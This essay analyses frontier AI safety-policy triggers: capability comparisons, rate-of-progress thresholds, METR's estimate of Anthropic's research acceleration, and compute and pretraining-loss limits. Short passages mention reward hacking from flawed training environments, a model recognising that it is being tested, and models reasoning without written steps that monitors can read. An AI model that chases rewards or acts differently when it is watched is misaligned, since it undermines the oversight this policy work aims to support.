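| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 (test) | 1.7 (test) |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 (test) |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.7 (test) | 2.9 (test) |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.7 (test) |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.7 (test) | 4.8 (test) |

If each new model is compared with the previous one, the horizon grows almost fivefold without triggering a test. If it is compared with the last model tested, the increases add up until they trigger a test, so the untested increase always stays below a factor of 1.5. Anthropic's 2025 rule used the last model tested as the reference, and Google's does too.

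The European code is less clear about whether a model that used the exemption can become the reference for the next one. It probably can't, because a reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the code describes the exempted steps as parts of that assessment. If regulators read the code more loosely, developers could keep using the exemption for one "minor increase" after another indefinitely.

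Measurement error makes small improvements harder to detect. In the 100-task example, the interval extends eight points on either side of the difference. If a developer improved its model by six points with each of five releases, no release would differ significantly from the one before, although the total gain would be 30 points. The second release would already differ significantly from the original model, because the gain would be 12 points.

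A time limit also helps, but less as progress speeds up. In six months, the best horizon grows by a factor of 1.9 at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, and by a factor of 3.2 at one doubling every 3.6 months.

Anthropic promised to publish sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than a fixed reference, Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it published one for Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the AI research threshold, at which its policy required a written case about the risks of misaligned goals. This seems a sensible use of a comparison, because Anthropic could take the precaution without first settling whether a model had reached the threshold, a question it found hard to answer.

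However, a fixed reference eventually stops distinguishing between new models. Once they all clearly exceed Opus 4.5, the rule requires a report for every one. That is manageable for reports but might not be for demanding safeguards.

### References that move with the frontier

Some rules compare a model with the best current models. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code urged the Commission to apply the obligations only to risks specific to the most advanced models. On this reading, a model can drop out of the strictest category because others have overtaken it, even though its own capabilities haven't changed.

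The argument for such a rule is that a weaker model adds little danger when attackers can already use a stronger one. This argument holds only if the stronger model is equally easy to misuse. If all the strongest models have good safeguards, an attacker may prefer an older model without them.

Competitor clauses rely on a similar argument, that a developer's own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that others unavoidably pose. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. Suppose five developers offer equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the danger, but if all five withdrew, most of the danger would disappear. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival prevents two companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, but the least careful developer can still lead the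 others to lower their safeguards toward its own standard.

Anthropic adds some protection against misuse of the argument. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company can then signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high while still going ahead. Such a signal informs governments and the public but does not itself reduce the risk.

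Competitor clauses also rely on weaker evidence than comparisons between a company's own models. A rival's public model may refuse dangerous requests, which hides what it could do without safeguards, and outsiders can't test a rival's unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether its competitor commitments apply. Since one of them requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, it will probably rarely bind the company. The European code is stricter, accepting another company's model as a reference only if the developer has enough information about it.

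### Deciding when to test

The objections matter much less when a comparison decides only whether to run more tests. A false alarm then wastes some time and money, and the next scheduled test can still reveal a missed increase. If the comparison decides whether a model needs safeguards, a developer that misses an increase can release a dangerous model without them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests that developers err on the side of testing too many models.

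The European exemption falls between these two uses. A developer must still assess the new model, but it does not need outside evaluators, who are the most likely to use different tasks. If the developer's tasks understate the capabilities of both the new model and the reference model, the comparison will look reassuring, and only a test with different tasks is likely to reveal the error.

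## Triggers based on the rate of progress

A policy can also respond to how fast a developer's models are improving, regardless of how capable any one of them is. If *g*_base is the yearly growth in capability during some earlier period and *g*_now is the current growth, a rate trigger is

*g*_now / *g*_base > *k*

where *k* is a multiple fixed in advance. Much of the error in measured levels cancels in this ratio. A shift drops out, as it does from any trend. A stretch drops out too, because it multiplies both rates by the same factor. What remains is each model's own error and any change in what a point on the scale means between the two periods.

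### Thresholds stated as rates

In version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Version 3.1, from April, specified that this meant growth in capabilities rather than in researchers' productivity, and that Anthropic would consider the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects capability growth at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

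By version 3.4, in force since July, the second route had become harder to meet. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". The stricter baseline is defensible, because progress comes in bursts and an ordinary burst shouldn't count as automation. But Anthropic tightened the wording only months before it had to say whether it had crossed the threshold.

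A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable". Anthropic must then get an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report on the model, and its commitments about competitors also apply. Anthropic recommends that any developer at this point be able to protect its models against state-backed thieves and malicious insiders, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

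The rate in OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is five times the pace of progress in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's threshold for research acceleration has no numerical rate.

An example protocol for testing autonomous AI, published by METR in 2024, contains an early form of the idea. It sorts tasks into seven levels, each with tasks four times as long as the level below. A model's score, *L*, is the sum of its average success rates on the levels. It corresponds to a time horizon of 4^*L* minutes, so a score of 3 means 64 minutes. METR suggested that safeguards should depend on this score and on how fast it was rising, but it named no critical rate. The score's growth mattered mainly because a developer deciding whether to train a larger model has to allow for what that model will be able to do. METR also listed as an open question what capabilities an AI would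 need to double the pace of AI progress.

### What a doubling requires

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power for training, and better methods make each unit three times as effective, so "effective compute" grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, two years of this growth happen in one year, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

AI researchers mainly speed up improvements in methods, since computing power depends on chips and money. If computing power still grows threefold, methods have to improve 81/3 = 27-fold in the year, which is three ordinary years of improvement. Cotra (2026) arrives at a similar figure, 2.5 to 3 times the normal rate, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

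Researchers' labor is itself only one input to better methods, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two inputs matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to

√(labor × experiments)

With the same experiments, tripling that progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research is faster. Doubling researchers' productivity speeds up methods by a factor of only √2 (about 1.41) and overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that engineers who work 1.6 times as fast speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.2.

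Anthropic wrote that the clarification in version 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance. On these assumptions, however, AI would have to help researchers more than four times as much under one reading of version 3.0 as under the other.

The same arithmetic makes a company's internal output a poor trigger. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the quality of the code hasn't changed, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and even a doubling would be far short of a factor of nine.

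Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12, close to Cotra's estimate of ten. But METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

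On November 5, 2026, METR, an outside group, published its own estimate of such a rate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

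Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, it said, the confidential details could speed up rival developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the disagreement.

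The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's in-house capability index. METR estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the new rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

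Based partly on redacted evidence, METR's overall judgment is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Mowshowitz notes that including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI progress, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

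Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is disputed. In August, its public Risk Report estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

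METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who did not work on METR's review, read it and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

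These positions are all compatible with a true value close to two. A rate threshold has the same weakness as an eight-hour threshold when the measured value is close to the threshold.

### How to estimate a change of slope

Analysts usually measure acceleration by splitting a series of scores at a *breakpoint*, fitting a straight line to each part and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an earlier model as the breakpoint, according to a third party's summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

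This ratio is much harder to measure than a single slope. Suppose *n* models appear evenly over *T* years, and each score has an independent error with standard deviation *σ*. The standard error of one line through all of them is about

*σ*√12 / (*T*√*n*)

If an analyst splits the period in the middle and fits a line to each half, each line has half the models and half the time, so the standard error of its slope is 2√2 times that of the overall slope. Subtracting one slope from the other multiplies the error by another √2. The change in slope therefore has four times the standard error of the overall slope, and measuring it as precisely over the same period would take 16 times as many models.

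Index scores are noisy enough to affect triggers based on the rate of progress. Epoch AI gave the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7, or a standard deviation of a little over two points. The recent trend on AECI is about 29 points a year, and METR's ratio implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

Suppose a developer's pace has just risen from 15 to 29 points a year. It finishes a model every month and a half, and each score has an independent error of two points. After six months, five models give an interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 for the ratio of the new pace to the old, even if the old pace is known exactly. After a year, nine models narrow the interval to between 1.7 and 2.2, so the developer still can't tell whether its pace has doubled.

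METR's interval for AECI extends from about 21% below the estimate to 47% above it. With an interval of the same proportions, an estimate of acceleration would have to exceed 2.5 for the whole interval to be above Anthropic's factor of two, and fall below 1.4 for the whole interval to be below it. OpenAI's factor of five would be much easier to recognize. A developer that used to gain 15 points a year would gain about 19 in a quarter instead of 4, a change far larger than the noise. But its progress would already have sped up by factors of two, three and four without reaching the threshold.

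### Breakpoints and benchmarks

The choice of breakpoint can make progress appear to accelerate when the underlying pace hasn't changed. In this invented example, a developer finishes a model every quarter and gains four points each time, except that the sixth model gains ten because the developer made it unusually large. The nine scores are 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 26, 30, 34 and 38.

| Models in the earlier line | Models in the later line | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Apparent acceleration |
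| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | 4 to 9 | 16 | 21.5 | 1.34 |
| 1 to 5 | 5 to 9 | 16 | 20.8 | 1.30 |
| 1 to 5 | 6 to 9 | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 6 | 6 to 9 | 19.4 | 16 | 0.82 |

Only the third choice gives the right answer, because it allows the scores to jump between the two lines. Moving the breakpoint one model later turns the apparent acceleration into a slowdown.

Anthropic's real series may contain such a jump. Mythos Preview was much stronger than the models before it, and Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at that point and no other change. The unreleased models rule this out because they continue to rise faster than the old trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to allow for both a jump and a change of slope, and found that the slope increased by a factor of 1.63, or 1.69 if researchers took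 ten weeks to start benefiting from the new model.

| Analysis of Anthropic's pace | Acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| METR, AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump and change of slope at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |
| METR, overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

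dprkay's figures come from a quick redrawing of a published chart, and METR saw far more data. Still, every row in the table points to some acceleration, while most of the single estimates are below the factor of two that the policy requires.

A computer can choose the breakpoint instead. One of the methods Epoch AI used in its own study of acceleration picks either one straight line or two, depending on which has the lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as the fit gets closer and rises with each extra parameter. A breakpoint adds two parameters, its date and the new slope, so with 20 models the sum of squared errors has to fall by about 26% before the method picks two lines. The penalty for extra parameters reduces the risk of finding breaks in random noise, but it doesn't help an analyst distinguish a real change of pace from a jump if the formula has no term for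 a jump.

The choice of benchmarks affects the slopes too. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that this slightly changed the scores of all the models on the chart. A small change in scores matters little for a trend over many years but more for a ratio of two short slopes, especially if it raises the newest models' scores more than the rest.

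When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so the wider comparison could hide part of a real acceleration. dprkay also suspects that indices tend to form straight lines, because benchmark makers respond to the latest models and developers respond to the latest benchmarks. If so, an index could hide acceleration.

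### Causes other than automation

Anthropic's threshold depends on why progress has sped up, which can't be determined from the rate of progress alone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI drove most of the gain. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

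One such factor could be a new training method. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments that now covers METR's report, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models had a very similar break in 2024. Their slope on Epoch's index roughly doubled when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents at the time, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's slope doubled about a year later. nostalgebraist argues that if AI assistance were an additional cause, the industry's frontier should have sped up twice by now, but each company sped up only once.

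This is a serious alternative, and it fits the smaller acceleration that METR found across all developers. Further data could help decide between the two explanations, because a one-time change of method should leave a new but steady slope, whereas AI that speeds up research should keep making the slope steeper as it improves. dprkay tentatively thinks the acceleration was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, which would favor the AI explanation. There are too few data to confirm this, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are redacted.

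Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a subtler possibility. Even if growth in training compute was normal, Anthropic may have greatly increased the computing power it uses for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which progress in methods is proportional to

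labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies researchers' labor, the company has a strong incentive to increase research compute in proportion, since extra ideas are of little use without experiments to test them. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI itself a share of about 44%, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

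Whether the extra compute should count as a separate cause is partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused that part of the acceleration indirectly. But the distinction matters for policy, because a regulator that wanted to slow progress could limit research compute much more easily than researchers' use of AI.

It also matters for Anthropic's threshold, which requires double the rate the company would expect *without* significant help from AI. Suppose the measured acceleration is *R* and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase. If the shares simply add up, the rate without AI would have been 1 + (1 − *s*)(*R* − 1) times the old rate, and the ratio that the policy calls for is

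*R* / (1 + (1 − *s*)(*R* − 1))

With METR's figures of 1.9 for the measured acceleration and 80% for AI's share of it, the ratio is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. For the ratio to reach two at the same share, the measured acceleration would have to be about 2.7. If AI's share were half or less, the ratio could never reach two, however fast progress became, because the other causes would raise the baseline too.

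On this reading, Anthropic had probably not crossed its threshold by October, although a threefold acceleration would have been enough, and METR would not find one surprising. Cotra's summary of the policy includes only the comparison with the fastest earlier rate, which much more strongly suggests that Anthropic crossed the threshold. Careful readers can therefore accept all of METR's numbers and still disagree about whether it did.

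### A rate belongs to a company

Even when people agree on why progress sped up, the rate doesn't show which model is dangerous. Suppose a company uses model A to speed up its research and builds models B and C with A's help. The faster pace shows up in the scores of B and C, but A automated the work. Thieves who stole A would not get the same acceleration unless they also had the company's chips and research staff. A second developer with a license to use A might speed up a great deal or hardly at all. Anthropic's policy still has to use the company-wide rate to decide which models are "highly capable", because outside review and other requirements apply to those models.

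This also makes the signal late. METR thought Anthropic's July 15 models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, but it published this view 113 days after that date. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would make about seven months of ordinary progress in that time. Part of the delay came from publication, and the company had its own figures sooner. But measuring the rate of progress takes several models, and researchers need time to make full use of each new one. Anthropic's wording allows for the delay by covering a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. A forecast can trigger the safeguards earlier, but using one means relying on judgment again.

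### Which dangers depend on speed

Rate of progress is the wrong trigger for the risk that models help people make weapons, because that risk depends on the level of capability. If a developer's models gain 15 points every year, its acceleration stays at exactly one, but the models will eventually pass any fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus poses the same risk whether progress was fast or slow. Also, a developer that doubled its pace for two years and then returned to normal would drop back below a rate threshold, but its models would keep every capability they had gained.

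The same applies to cyberattacks, where the danger depends on which defenses a model can defeat today. The rate of progress does affect how often developers should test for such abilities. If capabilities grow twice as fast, the three to six months between Anthropic's Risk Reports contain as much progress as six to twelve months did before. A policy could shorten the interval in proportion to the measured rate. If that measurement were wrong, developers would test somewhat too often or too rarely, which is less serious than leaving a dangerous model without safeguards.

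AI research is different because the speed of progress is itself a large part of the danger. Anthropic watches this field because faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. When the doubling time halves, developers and governments have half as long to prepare before models reach any given threshold. Faster progress may also speed up later progress, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

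If AI replaced every researcher at a company one for one and worked at the same speed, a trigger based only on the rate of progress would miss the change, even though people might no longer understand or check the research. Anthropic's threshold would cover that case, because full substitution for its research staff also meets it. A threshold based only on full substitution would miss AI that greatly accelerates research before fully automating it. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR criticized Anthropic's argument for missing this possibility.

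## Triggers based on computing power and training loss

The levels, comparisons and rates discussed so far all come from scores on test tasks, but training compute and pretraining loss can be measured without such tasks. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, when it learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave like an assistant. A developer can know both far more precisely than anyone can know a time horizon.

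### How compute and loss are related

Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and each token of text:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 10^26 operations.

To measure loss, the developer shows the model text that was not in its training data and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over *n* tokens,

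loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*

If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61)/3, or about 0.80. *Perplexity* is e^loss, so loss and log-perplexity are the same number. Here perplexity is 2.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

More compute lowers loss in a very regular way, as Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues showed in 2020. According to *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter, the relationship is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude when both axes are logarithmic. A simple formula with that property is

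*L* = (*C*₀ / (*E* × *C*))^*α*

where *C* is compute, *E* is the efficiency of the training methods relative to some starting year, and *C*₀ is the compute that gave a loss of 1 in that year. The product *E* × *C* is *effective compute*. (Fuller versions add a constant for the part of any text that no model could predict.) In this invented example, *α* is 0.05 and *C*₀ is 10^25.

| Operations | Loss with the starting methods | Loss with methods ten times as efficient |
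| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 10^25 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10^26 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Training with ten times the compute lowers loss by 11%, and so does using training methods that are ten times as efficient. A threshold based on loss would account for both improvements, but one based on the number of training operations accounts only for the increase in compute.

### Compute thresholds in law

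The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so falls under the rules on systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities. California's and New York's laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, and California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

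Counting operations has some advantages for deciding which developers the rules cover. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, and an operation is the same at every company.

But the laws' assumption that more capable models come from bigger pretraining runs is becoming outdated. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in January 2025 that frontier AI laws largely relied on this assumption just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, adds that many of them used far fewer, according to Anthropic's chief architect,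 Sam McCandlish, and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figures. Only people with the developer's records can therefore know precisely how much compute a model used.

Most of the year's Claude models would therefore not count as frontier models under the Californian definition, regardless of their capabilities. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the number of operations in one training run no longer indicates much about the resulting model.

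机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. If better methods make each operation three times as effective every year, as in Anthropic's example, this tenfold cut would offset a little over two years of progress.

### Testing again after a set increase

Companies' older rules used effective compute, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better training methods. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's 2025 rule used a fourfold increase.

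With the exponent in the invented example, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by about 7%. Because the exponent is small, a 1% error in the loss changes the estimated effective compute by about 22%, so a true fourfold increase could look like 3.3-fold or 4.9-fold. This error is tolerable for a rule that only decides when to test.

Anthropic explained that it had no metric for the effect of gains made after pretraining, so it based its alternative six-month limit on calendar time. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's later example, it would take about seven and a half months to quadruple, so the six-month limit would usually have come first.

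### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss to set limits on training, a much more demanding use than scheduling tests. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI systems mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. In the central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone might be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

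Training loss has advantages as a trigger. It summarizes broad capability in one number and does not saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may help them anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which is a perplexity of about two if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

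*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's released models and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach a threshold of 0.70 in two and a half months at the new rate and in almost a year and a half at the old one. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as 4 to 10 times, which would put the crossing 1.7 to 4.4 months away. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the rate of decline, whereas much of the uncertainty about an eight-hour time horizon threshold came from not knowing the model's current time horizon.

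However, a date for reaching 0.70 does not establish when a dangerous capability will appear. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

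Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. The table lists pretraining loss alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. The two companies measure loss on different scales.

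| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. A retesting rule based only on loss would not have required new tests of Anthropic's Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, while their score rose by more than ten points.

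Anthropic's 2026 models show smaller mismatches. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index score (175.8 against 177.4). Loss fell by 0.002 from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, yet the score rose by nearly the same amount each time (4.7 and 4.8 points). Index scores contain errors, so the small differences may not mean much, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is far too large to be noise.

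How fast does capability grow if loss stays the same? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date:

ECI = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × date

The value of *c* was 6.9 points a year, with an interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) would have continued with loss held fixed. If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply exactly, since developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving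 their models.

At five index points per doubling of the time horizon, a gain of 6.9 points in a year at the same loss makes the horizon about 2.6 times as long. Loss could still be measured precisely, but the capability allowed by a fixed limit on loss would keep rising. In about a year and a half, it would rise by the full width of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Making loss look worse

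Kaplan also expects a limit to distort the number it limits, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or format its training text differently from the evaluation text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by raising it. A developer that wanted to look worse on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

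Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case of gaming a limit on loss. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero makes its loss infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have more trouble deciding whether an unusual training objective is a trick or an honest choice. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Davidmanheim thinks that loss is still harder to game than most alternatives. But a limit on loss needs someone outside the company to enforce it, and Pachocki's post does not specify who that would be.

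### A push toward reinforcement learning

If developers are not allowed to improve pretraining, they can take a smaller base model and train it harder by reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this route more dangerous because a flaw in a training environment's rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic runs thousands of such environments, and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the company has evidence linking flawed ones to some recent incidents.

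Kaplan's data on this come from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67.

This is the weakest of his three arguments. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. The comparison varies the strength of pretraining, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that more reinforcement learning makes a model worse. There is also evidence against the argument. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, but he replies that the models used as monitors would improve as well.

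### Loss at different companies

Anthropic and OpenAI use different evaluation text and divide text into tokens differently, so a loss of 0.237 at Anthropic and 0.761 at OpenAI does not mean that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. The first reports a loss per token of 1.00 and the second 0.77. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a limit on loss per token would wrongly place its models closer to the limit than OpenAI's.

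Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this part of the problem, and Ivanov made a similar correction. The loss still depends on which text is used to measure it. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's caution that the two published curves can be compared in shape but not in height. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared dataset.

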